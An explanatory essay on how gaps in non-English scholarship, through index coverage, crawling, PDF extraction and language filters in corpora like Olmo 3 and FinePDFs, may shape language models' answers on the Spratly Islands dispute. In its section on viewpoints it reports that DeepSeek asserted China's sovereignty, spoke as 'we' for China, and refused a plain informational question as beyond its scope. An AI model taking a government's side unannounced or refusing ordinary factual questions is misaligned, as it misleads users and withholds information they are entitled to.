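# How gaps in non-English scholarship affect what language models say about international disputes

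## How a scholar's argument reaches a language model, or fails to

A language model is trained to predict the next word in text its developer collected, so its answers about territorial claims, wars and rival versions of history depend heavily on that text. More of it is in English than in any other language. Historians and lawyers in Hanoi, Manila or Beijing also write about these disputes in their own languages, often in journals that the big international databases do not list. If that work is missing from the training text, a model may lean towards what English-language authors, or governments with large publishing budgets, have put online.

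Gaps in non-English scholarship may affect what language models say about international disputes, but researchers have tested this kind of effect mostly on news and general web pages, and have less evidence about scholarship itself. Findings about newspapers may well hold for journals too, but that is an inference by analogy.

### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

Training starts with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large collection of text, the training corpus, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next would have scored higher. Over the whole corpus, training pushes down the sum

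−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens in order. Nothing in that sum rewards truth or good footnotes. Roughly speaking, a claim that appears in ten thousand documents gets ten thousand nudges, and a claim in one document gets one.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows most of the recipe behind the open model Olmo 3, first trains the model to imitate about 2.1 million examples. It then uses 150,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to shift the model towards the preferred kind. Many of the examples are of chat, mathematics and coding. But a developer who wanted the model to refuse every question about disputed islands, or to answer with a neutral list of claimants, would teach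 it to do so during post-training.

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, less than one percent as much. Between the two, developers run a stage called midtraining on text they think is better than average. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, about 5% of them from science PDFs.

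Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. A search system finds the documents that most closely match the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer using those passages and what it learned in training. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) used this method for questions about 251 disputed territories, retrieving the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages for each question.

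### The Spratly Islands dispute

The Spratlys are about 200 islets, reefs and banks in the southern South China Sea. China, Taiwan and Vietnam each claim all of them, and Brunei, Malaysia and the Philippines claim some, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Vietnam occupies the most features and Taiwan the largest one, Itu Aba. China controls seven, where it built about five square miles of artificial land between 2013 and 2015. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington think-tank project, tracks the outposts by satellite. Its *Slow and Steady* puts Vietnam's holdings at 27 features, only 10 of them islets, and its *Under Pressure* puts the Philippines' at nine. Malaysia holds five and Brunei none.

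In 2013 the Philippines took China to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that governs how far a country's rights extend from its coast. *The South China Sea Arbitration* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016) summarises the unanimous award of 12 July 2016. The arbitrators found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources inside the "nine-dash line", a line on Chinese maps that takes in most of the South China Sea. They also found that no Spratly feature can generate an exclusive economic zone, the belt of up to 200 nautical miles in which a state controls fishing and drilling. Finally, they found that China had violated the Philippines' rights in the Philippine zone.

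The tribunal stated explicitly that it was not ruling on sovereignty over land, including the islands, and it drew no boundary.

China refused to take part. It argued in a 2014 position paper that the real subject was territorial sovereignty, which the Convention does not cover, and it has kept that position since. In July 2026 a spokesperson called the award "illegal, null and void" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 14, 2026*). A few days earlier, fourteen governments, including the Philippines, Japan, Britain and the United States, had called it final and legally binding on the maritime claims (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on the 10th anniversary* of the award, 2026).

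The arbitrators relied heavily on historical evidence because they needed to know what the reefs looked like before anyone built on them, and whether the islands had ever supported a settled community. They obtained records from British and French archives and concluded that small groups of fishermen had used the islands and that Japanese companies had tried to mine guano there, but that no stable community had lived on them. Because the dispute continues, a historian who finds a new document on that question can still contribute to it.

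### One article's path

Suppose a historian in Hanoi writes a Vietnamese-language article on who used the Spratlys before the Second World War. It runs to 10,000 syllables, opens with an English abstract and quotes French colonial files at length. The obstacles this imaginary article faces are real. If the journal exists only in print, the argument never reaches a language model. Suppose the journal also posts a scan on its website.

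A scholarly index is a database of academic publications, such as Web of Science, Scopus or OpenAlex, and the big ones often omit small Vietnamese journals. An article in one of these journals can still reach a language model, since web crawlers don't rely on Scopus to find pages. But the omission makes this less likely, because fewer scholars find the article, fewer pages link to it, and anyone who builds a corpus of papers from an index's list will miss it.

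If the journal charges readers, a crawler gets only the abstract page. A large publisher can sell AI developers a licence to its archive, but a small faculty journal in Hanoi has probably never received such an offer.

If the scan is free to read, it may end up in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which many training corpora come. About 40% of its documents pass a detector for English, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). The bigger problem for a journal article is its format. Most corpora use only ordinary web pages, and PDFs make up about 0.6% of the archive. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, tried to recover the PDFs, and its *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how documents are lost. Until 2025, Common Crawl cut off every file at one megabyte; the limit is now five. Scans are especially likely to exceed it because they store each page as an image. In one crawl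 from 2023, 25.6% of PDFs were incomplete, compared with about 2% of web pages. The team tried to download 303 million files again and got 162 million. The success rate was much lower for older crawls because so many of the links had died.

Next, software has to extract the text. A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page and does not reliably record the order of its sentences. A scan contains only an image, so it needs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image into text. Hugging Face could not afford to run the best OCR on every file, so the team trained a classifier to pick out the files that needed it. The classifier scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. A scan that it missed would yield little usable text. The OCR models also sometimes output names or whole pages that are not in the original. Even small errors can change the meaning of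 Vietnamese text, because some words differ only in their accents. For example, "ma" means "ghost" and "mạ" means "rice seedling".

Another program then guesses each document's language. Hugging Face set its thresholds so that at least 90% of the documents accepted for a language were in that language, even if this meant losing up to 90% of the genuine ones. Vietnamese is fairly easy to recognise, so the actual loss is probably much smaller, but an article with an English abstract and pages of French is harder to classify than most. Documents that fail go to the next most likely language or are labelled "unknown". *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) argues more generally that multilingual corpora often represent individual languages poorly, and cites work in which processing designed for one language did better.

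Quality filters may be a bigger obstacle to a historian's work. Hugging Face's main PDF collection applies one only to English, to remove spam. For a stricter edition, the team kept the top 10% of documents in each language by an "educational" score. That score is based on instructions to judge whether a text suits pupils "from primary school to grade school", with the top mark for text free of complex content. The team also tried instructions that favoured academic articles and multiple perspectives. Small models trained on the result did hardly better on benchmarks than models trained with no filter, so the team chose the schoolbook version. The team guessed that this was because none of its benchmarks tested expert knowledge. If that is right, the filter discards scholarship partly because the team had no test for what models learn from it.

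Hugging Face lists 7.72 billion tokens of Vietnamese in the main collection, compared with 33.03 billion of Chinese and 1,190.65 billion of English. Those totals cover PDFs of every kind. ViTco Clean, a small project on Hugging Face that cleans Vietnamese text, describes the Vietnamese PDFs as government circulars, legal texts, filings and course material, which suggests that few are history journals. The project kept only 33.8% of the PDFs it processed, and it rejected them most often for repeated headers, footers and table rows.

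Even if the article survives all this, a model is unlikely to retain its argument unless other texts repeat it. Vietnamese takes about 1.3 tokens a syllable by ViTco's measurements, so the article comes to some 13,000 tokens, or about one part in 450 million of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The argument can also reach the model without the article, if a newspaper, an encyclopedia page or a colleague writing in English restates it. The model then learns the restatement, including any omissions or errors.

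For most models, nobody outside the company can check any of this. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that even leading models with freely downloadable parameters, such as Llama 3, were released without their pretraining data.

Through retrieval, a language model can use an article that was missing from its training data, as long as the article is online and readable. Li and colleagues found that search systems favored documents in the language of the question, so an English question about the Spratlys will tend to bring back English pages.

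### What a viewpoint in an answer consists of

An answer takes sides most obviously when it endorses a claim. In February 2025 the Vietnamese website Nghiên cứu Biển Đông ("East Sea Studies", 2025) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek had answered a question about Vietnam's sovereignty by stating that "China has indisputable sovereignty over the Paracel and Spratly Islands". Some replies also used "we", apparently to mean China.

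Names can have the same effect less noticeably. Vietnam's foreign ministry uses "Truong Sa" and "East Sea", as in briefing remarks carried by the Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV World. Chinese officials call the South China Sea islands as a whole "Nanhai Zhudao", and the Philippine government calls the waters in its own zone the "West Philippine Sea". The usual English name for Truong Sa, "Spratly", comes from a British whaling captain, so it is hardly neutral either.

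An answer can also mislead by leaving out facts, even if every sentence in it is accurate. For example, it might describe dredging by China or Vietnam but not both. By the 2026 count in AMTI's *Keeping Score*, Vietnam has added roughly 2,771 acres in the Spratlys, and China's total is about 5,460 acres, which includes a very large new island in the Paracels, a separate group to the north. Likewise, "China lost the 2016 case" is true, but a reader who isn't told that the case left ownership open will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

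Tone towards a government is harder to identify. The fourteen governments called the award "landmark", and the Chinese spokesperson called the arbitration a "political farce". An answer that uses either phrase without attribution conveys that side's attitude as well as information.

Finally, a model can refuse to answer. When asked simply for information on the South China Sea disputes, DeepSeek replied that the question was beyond its scope, but similar questions on other occasions produced a list of claimants and a mention of China's militarisation of the islands. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông collected only a handful of examples from one early-2025 model, and it is based in a country with a stake in the disputes. Its examples illustrate the forms a viewpoint takes, but they are weak evidence of how often those forms occur, which can only be measured by asking the same question many times.

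Researchers often measure only part of this problem. Li and colleagues define geopolitical bias as a model giving different answers depending on the language of the question, for instance "Spain" in Spanish and "UK" in English for the same territory. The definition is useful, but a model that answered "China" for the Spratlys in every language would count as unbiased.

### Three possible causes of a slant

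DeepSeek's endorsement of the Chinese claim has at least three possible explanations. The training corpus may have contained far more text that treats the claim as settled than text that disputes it. The developer may have taught the model the official position, or a habit of caution, in post-training. Or the model may have searched the web and answered from documents that supported China's claim. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông notes that DeepSeek's terms of service place it under Chinese law, which makes the post-training explanation plausible, but concedes that it cannot establish government influence.

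A scholarly article can affect a model's answer by being missing from the training corpus or from the sources the model retrieves. Post-training can produce the same slant even when the corpus has no gap. It can also hide a gap, for example by training the model to list every claimant. So a slanted answer about the Spratlys is not by itself evidence that Vietnamese scholarship is missing.

Experiments can partly separate the causes of a slant. If the slant disappears when the search tool is off, the retrieved documents probably caused it. If it is absent after pretraining but present in the finished model, that suggests post-training introduced it, though this comparison is possible only when the developer releases the earlier version. Asking in several languages is of limited help because both the corpus and the effect of post-training can vary by language.

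Retrieval does not fully remove the effect of a model's existing leanings. Li and colleagues found that models could interpret the same passages selectively, to fit the answers they already tended to give. A model given the Vietnamese article might therefore still give the same answer as before.

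## What scholarly indexes contain, and who writes about disputes

The imaginary historian in Hanoi publishes in a journal that the big indexes probably leave out. How common such omissions are depends a lot on the index and on how reliable its language labels are. The studies below count papers, references and authors, so they are direct evidence about scholarship, but none of them tests a language model.

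### How much of each index is in English

Web of Science, owned by Clarivate, is the oldest and most selective of the large indexes. Its own editorial team decides what to include. Scopus, from the publisher Elsevier, relies on a board of outside researchers and puts more weight on size. Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, counted 27 million documents from 2008 to 2017 in Scopus and 23 million in the parts of Web of Science they had access to. Microsoft Academic, which collected papers the way a web search engine does, had 73 million. They checked by hand 30 Microsoft Academic documents that were missing from Scopus and judged four to be clearly not scientific. Elsewhere in the collection they found personal blog posts. Microsoft has since discontinued the database, but most of its records are now in OpenAlex, a free index that the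 non-profit OurResearch launched in 2022.

Web of Science is more selective than OpenAlex, and a larger share of its articles is in English. Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, compared articles published between 2000 and 2020. English articles made up 96.4% of those in Web of Science and, if OpenAlex's own language labels are correct, 75% of those in OpenAlex. Japanese papers were 31 times as frequent in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, and Korean papers were 60 times as frequent.

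Web of Science has also remained almost entirely in English. Its English share dipped between 2006 and 2010, when the database added more non-English journals, but soon recovered and reached 97.6% in 2017, according to *The differing meanings of indicators under different policy contexts* (2019). Clarivate offers separate Chinese, Russian and Arabic citation databases, but most studies use only the core collection.

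The best source on change over time is *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025), a Université de Montréal study of 88 million articles and conference papers from Dimensions, another index that tries to include nearly everything. The English share of these papers fell from 93.86% in 1990 to 85.51% in 2023. Yearly output in English grew from 877,493 papers to almost five million, but output in Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish grew faster. Indonesian went from almost nothing to 2.69% of all papers, after Indonesia's government ordered universities in 2014 to make their publications freely available. French, the second most common language in 1990, fell to about 1%.

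English is slightly less dominant in the social sciences and humanities, which include history, law and politics. Its share there is 91.33% in the preprint. The figure in the 2026 journal version is 89.91%, according to Research Information's *English dominance in scholarly publishing declines, new languages gain ground*.

Part of the fall from 94% to 85% comes from better record-keeping, as Pradier and colleagues acknowledge. If an index starts listing Indonesian journals that existed all along, Indonesian appears to grow. Their method also counts only papers with a DOI, a permanent identifier that costs the publisher money. They cite a survey in which 54% of the Latin American journals in a large open-access directory had no permanent identifiers. The 85% figure leaves out faculty journals without DOIs, so the true English share is probably lower.

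In *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing*, Khanna, Ball and colleagues (2022) studied journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. They found 25,671 journals largely absent from the main indexes, Web of Science and Scopus. These journals have published 5.8 million items in 60 languages. About 80% of them are in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and 46% are in the social sciences. For language models, it may matter more that 84% charge neither readers nor authors, because a web crawler can open these journals. An article in a small free journal in Hanoi is therefore easier for a crawler to reach than an English article behind a publisher's paywall.

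### Papers with the wrong language label

OpenAlex identifies a paper's language by running a language detector on the abstract, or on the title if there is no abstract, and not on the full text. Since most non-English papers also have an English title and abstract, the detector can easily misclassify a Chinese article as English.

To see how often this happens, 14 people on Céspedes and colleagues' team searched for the full texts of 6,836 articles. A purely random sample would have been nearly all English, so they drew extra articles from languages with fewer articles and corrected for this by weighting. If OpenAlex assigns a language to *N* articles and the team could verify *n* of them, each verified article counts as *N*/*n* articles in the final estimate.

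More than 3% of the articles labelled English were in Chinese, which scales up to about 5.5 million articles. The team estimated that another 4 million were in Russian and 3.6 million in Korean. Far fewer English papers were labelled Chinese or Russian, so the errors did not cancel out. By contrast, OpenAlex overstates French and German. After correction, English makes up 68% of OpenAlex. The number of Chinese papers roughly doubles and the number of Russian papers almost triples, but no language other than English reaches 5%.

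The estimate of 5.5 million is rough. The team sampled at most 1,335 articles with an English label, so the 3% figure rests on about forty articles at most. A count of forty has a sampling error of around 30% either way. The checkers also couldn't find the text of 986 articles, and 19% of those they verified weren't research articles. The correction is surely in the right direction, but "several million" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

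*Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (Mongeon, Hare and colleagues, 2025) compares how Web of Science and OpenAlex label the 5.9 million articles and reviews from 2021 to 2023 that both indexes contain. Web of Science labels 3,915 of them as written in Chinese, while OpenAlex labels 394. By Web of Science's labels, 99.31% of the shared papers are in English, so nearly all of OpenAlex's linguistic variety comes from papers that Web of Science doesn't have.

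A paper with the wrong language label is still in the index, but it is hard to find. The corrected totals and error rates in Céspedes and colleagues' study imply that a search of OpenAlex for Chinese-language papers would return only about a third of those it holds, and the proportion for Russian is about the same. Anyone who used those labels to build a Chinese or Russian collection would wrongly conclude that few papers were available.

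### The Chinese papers that OpenAlex stopped collecting

OpenAlex's data on China has a second problem. By its count, Chinese institutions published as many English-language papers as American institutions in 2011, but the Chinese count then fell sharply to a low in 2016. Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth instead.

Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, traced the strange bump in OpenAlex's data on China to a change in where OpenAlex got its papers. More than 4,500 journals present in 2011 were gone by 2016, and 92% of the papers in those journals had come from CNKI, the largest bibliographic database in China. CNKI supplied 60–70% of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011, 34.7% in 2014 and 1.6% in 2016. Without the CNKI papers, the bump disappears. The researchers also checked whether OpenAlex had credited foreign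 institutions to China by mistake and later fixed the error, but the 50 largest institutions with papers in 2011 and none in 2016 were all in China.

And the papers weren't in English. When the team checked a sample of CNKI papers with an English label, 99% were in Chinese.

The reason the supply dried up is less certain. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI, a Chinese company, tightened access for overseas users, which blocked automated collection, but they call their evidence circumstantial. If they are right, English-speaking gatekeepers had little to do with this gap.

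By the time of the 2016 South China Sea arbitration award, OpenAlex was adding almost nothing from CNKI. Much of what Chinese lawyers and historians wrote in response to the award in Chinese-language journals is therefore probably missing from OpenAlex. This is an inference from the dates, since the study did not sort papers by topic.

The two hand checks disagree about Korea. Zheng and colleagues found few mislabelled papers there or in France, and many in Indonesia, whereas the Montréal estimate was that 3.6 million Korean papers were wrongly labelled as English. The samples may explain the difference, because Zheng and colleagues looked only at papers for which OpenAlex records an institution in the country concerned, and OpenAlex often lacks that information.

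### Citations run towards English

Even if the Hanoi article never reaches a language model, its argument may reach one through a colleague who cites the article in English. How often this happens depends partly on how often authors cite work in other languages.

Scholars rarely cite work that isn't in English. Pradier and colleagues examined 1.48 billion references and found that 98.89% point to English documents. Even in Indonesia and Brazil, where authors publish a lot in their own languages, at least 92% of references go to English works. The share is slightly lower for books than for articles, with 87% of references to monographs going to English ones. All these figures somewhat overstate the share of citations that go to English works, because the databases record reference lists far more often for English papers than for others.

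Does this reflect a preference for one's own language, or only the fact that most papers are in English? The study uses a ratio to tell the two apart:

preference = (share of a language's references that go to the same language) ÷ (that language's share of all publications)

If half the references in a language's papers are to works in the same language, and that language accounts for a tenth of all papers, the ratio is 5. Indonesian has a very high ratio, since more than a quarter of the references in Indonesian articles are to other Indonesian articles. The ratio for English is close to 1, and Pradier and colleagues conclude that English-language authors cite works in English because those are the works available to cite.

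That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. English makes up about 85% of publications, so its ratio could not exceed 1.2 even if every English paper cited only English work. The measure therefore can't detect a strong preference in English, as it can in a language with few publications.

Saier, Färber and Tsereteli (2021), in *Cross-Lingual Citations in English Papers*, identified citations of foreign works without using language labels. Authors who cite a foreign work often add "(in Russian)" or "(in Chinese)" after the title, so the team searched 39.7 million references for such notes. The team found them in 0.08% of references and in one in every 66 papers. The method misses many French and German works, which authors seldom mark, but almost none in Russian, Chinese or Japanese. The papers were all in physics, mathematics and computer science.

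Historians cite differently. Saier and colleagues describe an earlier count of four English-language humanities journals, covering history, classics, linguistics and philosophy, in which 21.3% of citations went to works in other languages. This is somewhat encouraging for the Hanoi article, but the languages counted separately were all European, and a classicist citing German scholarship is little evidence that a maritime historian will cite Vietnamese scholarship.

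In the science papers, 37% of the cross-language citations came from authors in countries where people mainly speak the cited language, and 26% from authors in English-speaking countries. The person most likely to cite a Vietnamese argument in English may well be another Vietnamese scholar. But scholars tend to cite less of their local literature when they write in English. In another study that Saier and colleagues review, Russian works made up 21% of Russian scholars' citations when they published in Russian and 10% when they published in English.

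Non-English scholarship often cites work in English. Gong, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *The citation advantage of foreign language references for Chinese social science papers*, studied 950,302 papers in a Chinese index and found a steep rise in references to foreign work, the vast majority of it in English. Papers with foreign references were also cited more, although that advantage shrank as such references became more common. Web of Science and Scopus miss many of the citations from non-English work. *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) traced citations to a set of well-known English papers. Of the citations that only Google Scholar found, 20–38% came from non-English documents, depending on the field, compared with at most 3% of the rest.

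*Anglicization of science in China* examined whether Chinese papers also appear in English under another title, using 2.2 million publications from projects funded by China's natural science foundation. About a third were in Chinese, and they overlapped only slightly with the English ones. Social science projects published in Chinese more often than the others did. Most of these papers cover subjects far removed from territorial disputes, but if historians and lawyers publish similarly, a Chinese article missing from the indexes usually has no English version.

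### Who publishes on international relations

International relations (IR) is the academic field that studies how states deal with one another, including in disputes over islands. Scholars in the field have complained for decades that it isn't very international. Amitav Acharya gave the complaint its current name, "Global IR", in 2014, when he was president of the International Studies Association, the field's main professional body. He argued that scholars had drawn the field's theories from European and American experience and treated that experience as universal. He wanted to keep those theories and add to them, drawing on world history and the ideas of other regions. He also warned against the opposite mistake, in which scholars declare their own country's traditions unique and end up serving its rulers.

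The imbalance is hard to measure because scholars move between countries. A Vietnamese scholar at an Australian university counts as Australian if one looks only at the employer. In *Diversity in IR authorship around the world*, Lohaus and Wemheuer-Vogelaar (2020) examined the authorship of about 2,400 articles published in 17 IR journals between 2011 and 2015. Once they took mobility into account, many journals were more geographically diverse than they first appeared. But most of the research that is visible worldwide came from people who had trained in a relatively small part of the world.

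*The Global Division of Labor in a Not So Global Discipline* (Wemheuer-Vogelaar, Kristensen and Lohaus, 2022) compared four prestigious North Atlantic journals with others, including ten from Latin America, Africa and Asia. In the prestigious group, 29.1% of articles were pure theory, and 95% of those had authors based in the "core", roughly North America and Western Europe. Authors everywhere tended to write about their own region, especially those outside the core. If this pattern holds for the South China Sea, scholars from the region supply much of the detail about reefs and fishing grounds, while the general ideas for interpreting it come from elsewhere.

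Access has improved in some places. In *Crossing the Global South Frontier*, a 2025 study of ten leading IR journals, Cerioli and Barasuol found that Latin American authors had become more visible, but that their presence was often symbolic and conditional. *Epistemic hegemony*, however, used data on the International Studies Association's journals and concluded that they are not currently receptive to non-Western scholars.

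Most of this debate, including the debate about Global IR, takes place in English. Aydinli and Aydinli (2024), in *Exposing linguistic imperialism*, consider that a serious oversight, and they collected data on 135 indexed IR journals from 39 countries outside the traditional English-speaking world. Of the 12 journals in this group that are in the top quarter of a widely used ranking, nine publish only in English and three in a mixture of languages. The ranking is based on citations, and English articles have more potential readers, so this result does not show that the English journals are better or that the ranking is unfair.

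Some editors described pressure from the indexes to publish in English. The editors of a Spanish-language journal said Scopus had rejected it twice and advised them to consider publishing more papers in English, but they stayed with Spanish. Nearly half the editors who replied, however, said the pressure came from researchers who wanted recognition, and the editors of a Russian journal denied that Scopus had made any explicit demand.

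Aydinli and Aydinli followed 2,503 articles from journals that publish in English alongside other languages, and found that only 17 were cited in any of ten leading IR journals. Twelve of the mixed-language journals had enough data to test whether their English articles attracted more citations than the others. The difference was statistically significant in only one, a South American journal, where the Spanish articles did better. So if our historian had the article translated and published it in the same small journal, the people who dominate the field still might not read it.

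None of these studies separates out research on the South China Sea, by country or by language. They establish only the general pattern in the fields where that research appears.

### Non-English scholarship and the "unheard side"

Scholarship on a dispute does not divide neatly by language, with English work giving one side and work in other languages giving the other.

Scholarship written in another language can still draw mostly on English-language ideas. Aydinli and Aydinli read 162 articles in a Turkish international relations journal that publishes in both Turkish and English. More than 80% of the references in the Turkish articles were to English works. Only 11.8% of the Turkish articles drew on any theorist from outside the English-speaking world, compared with 17.4% of the English ones, even though the count included Foucault and Derrida. This is only one journal, and an author's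 choice of theorists doesn't determine which side they take in a dispute. Someone who cites only Americans can still defend Ankara's position on Cyprus.

Governments' positions are also available in English, often at great length. In 2013 Zhiguo Gao and Bing Bing Jia defended the nine-dash line in the *American Journal of International Law*, one of the field's central journals. They argued that the line stands for sovereignty over the islands inside it and for historic rights, such as fishing, in the surrounding waters. In 2018 the Chinese Society of International Law published a book-length attack on the arbitration, in English, in an Oxford University Press journal. Philippine lawyers write mainly in English. Somebody who reads only English can therefore find both the Chinese and the Philippine cases in detail, but will probably miss the work of local historians, in any country, who have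 found documents that don't fit the official case.

Some of the non-English work comes from institutions close to a government. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, the website that reported DeepSeek's answers about the Spratlys, belongs to the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, part of the foreign ministry. China has a state institute in Hainan devoted to the South China Sea. This doesn't make their research wrong, and a reader can check a quotation from a French colonial file no matter who pays the person quoting it. But ten articles from institutes that all have to respect one official line count as ten documents in pretraining, even though they are not ten independent opinions.

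Censorship can also remove scholarship from a collection after publication. In *Peering down the Memory Hole* (2019), the historian Glenn Tiffert compared the printed issues of two Chinese law journals from the 1950s with their online editions. Dozens of articles were missing from Chinese databases, including CNKI, and the databases gave no sign of the gaps. Some of the missing articles argued for legal principles that the Communist Party later condemned. Even complete access to CNKI would not give an AI developer the missing articles.

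English-language journals can be censored too. In 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked more than 300 articles and reviews from *The China Quarterly* on its website in China, at the request of a Chinese import agency, and restored them after academics protested. The text remained available outside China during the block, but if an article exists only in a domestic database, readers have no other copy to turn to when it is removed.

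Giving language models more Chinese or Vietnamese scholarship would therefore give them more official argument as well as more neglected evidence. The scholarship would still be worth having, since an archive that only Vietnamese historians have used is no less informative because some of them work for the state. But a developer could add more languages without making the material any more balanced.

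### The nine-dash line in scientific journals

In July 2011 the American journal *Science* published a review by Xizhe Peng of China's population history. The review included a map of China with the nine-dash line, although it had nothing to do with the South China Sea. Vietnamese scientists protested. The journal then stated in a printed note that it took no position on the territorial claim and was reviewing how it accepted maps.

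Similar maps had appeared in other journals, in papers on other unrelated subjects. In October 2011 *Nature* published an editorial on the quarrel, *Uncharted territory*, which argued that maps meant to advance disputed territorial claims have no place in scientific papers and urged researchers to keep politics out of their work.

This is harder for a Chinese scientist, because Chinese rules require published maps of the whole country to include the line, whatever the map is about. An ecologist mapping where an oak species grows can follow the rule and annoy readers in Hanoi and Manila, or leave the line out and risk trouble at home. Readers can therefore infer very little about the author's beliefs from the line's presence in such a paper, and nothing about whether the claim is sound, since the reviewers were presumably chosen for their expertise on oaks.

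Publishers have mostly settled for disclaimers. Springer Nature, which owns *Nature*, now includes a standard sentence in its articles to state that it is neutral on jurisdictional claims in maps.

In this dispute, the official Chinese position appeared in papers by non-Western authors in fully indexed English-language journals, and the scientists who objected were also non-Western. Counting papers by language or authors by region would not have shown this.

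The maps probably had little effect on language models that learn only from text, because the nine dashes are part of an image and the article around them is about population or trees. Such a model would be more likely to learn from the protest letters, the editorial and the publisher's disclaimer, which are text and nearly all in English.

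## How much scholarship is in training corpora, and in which languages

A model can learn from a paper listed in OpenAlex only if the paper is in its training corpus. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the whole corpus behind its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can check which papers it includes. The corpus contains a great deal of academic text, nearly all of it in English because Ai2 deliberately removed text in other languages.

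### Olmo 3's academic PDFs

*Olmo 3* reports that academic PDFs make up 805 billion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining mix, or 13.6%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%.

Ai2 collected the PDFs with its own crawler, which started from academic websites and paper repositories. The crawler followed site owners' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. By December 2024 it had found 238 million different files. Ai2 ran a language detector on the PDFs that contained digital text and discarded those not in English. After Ai2 also dropped spam and files whose text it could not extract, 160 million were left. Removing near-duplicates and documents with private information reduced that to 148 million. Ai2 then removed documents with too many tables or numbers, along with any non-English documents the first check had missed, which left 108 million.

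The Hanoi historian's article is a scan, so it would have skipped the first language check. It would almost certainly have failed the second.

Ai2 does not report how many PDFs it dropped for their language alone. The two rounds that included a language check removed about 118 million files between them, so the number can't be higher than that.

"Academic" is also a loose description of what remained, because a crawler that starts from university websites will pick up syllabuses and annual reports as well as articles. Placeholder Labs, a little-known project on Hugging Face, filtered Ai2's published pool of 101 million PDFs for signs of academic content and for clean text, and kept 35.2 million. This is weak evidence, because the project set its own thresholds and removed papers that other collections already had, but the amount of actual scholarship is probably well below 805 billion tokens.

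Ai2 sorted the PDFs into 24 topics, including politics, crime and law, and history and geography. In a test on 20,000 web pages, the sorting program found 79% of the pages about politics but only 57% of those about history and geography, so any count of the history papers in the corpus would be rough.

Ai2 also changed the proportions of the topics. It trained many small models on different mixes, tested each one, and chose the mix with the best predicted score. *Olmix* (2026), which describes the method, sorts the tests into mathematics, coding and question answering. For web pages, the chosen mix contained far more science and software than the original pool. A paper on who fished around Itu Aba in the 1930s would barely raise these scores.

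Older collections were in English too. S2ORC, which Ai2 built from its search engine Semantic Scholar, covers 81.1 million English-language articles, most of them without full text. Ai2 trained its previous models on peS2o, a cleaned-up subset of S2ORC. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Pile, another widely used corpus, took its papers from arXiv and PubMed Central, only in English. It names one partial exception, the training data for the multilingual model BLOOM, which included papers from HAL, the French national repository.

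### Collections that keep other languages

FinePDFs, a Hugging Face collection, has more than three trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. English accounts for about 40% of the tokens, close to its share of the web crawl the files came from. So a developer that doesn't deliberately remove other languages can end up with a much more multilingual collection than Ai2's.

Hugging Face does not count how many of the PDFs in its dataset are scholarly. The largest non-English sources include European Union law, Spain's official gazette, Japanese ministries and a website for Chinese company filings. Czech and Dutch university repositories are also among the largest, so the dataset contains some academic work in other languages. The English part includes arXiv and several scientific publishers, as well as hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.

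Common Corpus is more useful here because it has a separate scientific part. Langlais and colleagues assembled about two trillion tokens of out-of-copyright or openly licensed text, and the scientific part has 19.2 million documents and 281 billion tokens. The team built most of it by searching OpenAlex for papers with one of three open licences and following the links to the PDFs. Nearly 85% of the documents are in English. Separate French, Spanish and German collections supply a quarter of the tokens, about 71 billion.

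Common Corpus contains a fair amount of French scholarship but very little from the countries around the South China Sea. The whole corpus, including non-scholarly text, has 2.2 billion tokens of Chinese and 0.6 billion of Vietnamese. It has 36 billion of Latin, because much of its older material comes from American and European libraries.

Even the Vietnamese text in the corpus is probably not scholarship. Its documents average about 460 tokens, while the imaginary Hanoi article would have about 13,000. The corpus includes Wikipedia, so most of these documents are likely to be short encyclopedia entries.

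### What the filters do to non-English papers

None of these groups has measured how much non-English scholarship each filter removes. They do publish some figures that bear on it.

Olmo 3's training data excludes nearly all non-English text by design. Ai2 reports that its English filter removed only 2.4% of the 252.6 billion web pages it started with, although more than half of Common Crawl is in other languages. The figure is probably so low because the filter ran late, after rules about length, symbols and repetition had already removed most of the pages. Ai2 took those rules largely from a recipe for English. A rule that counts words, for example, can mistake a long Chinese page for a very short one, because Chinese has no spaces between words. If so, most of the non-English pages were removed before the language filter ran, and the 2.4% badly understates the loss.

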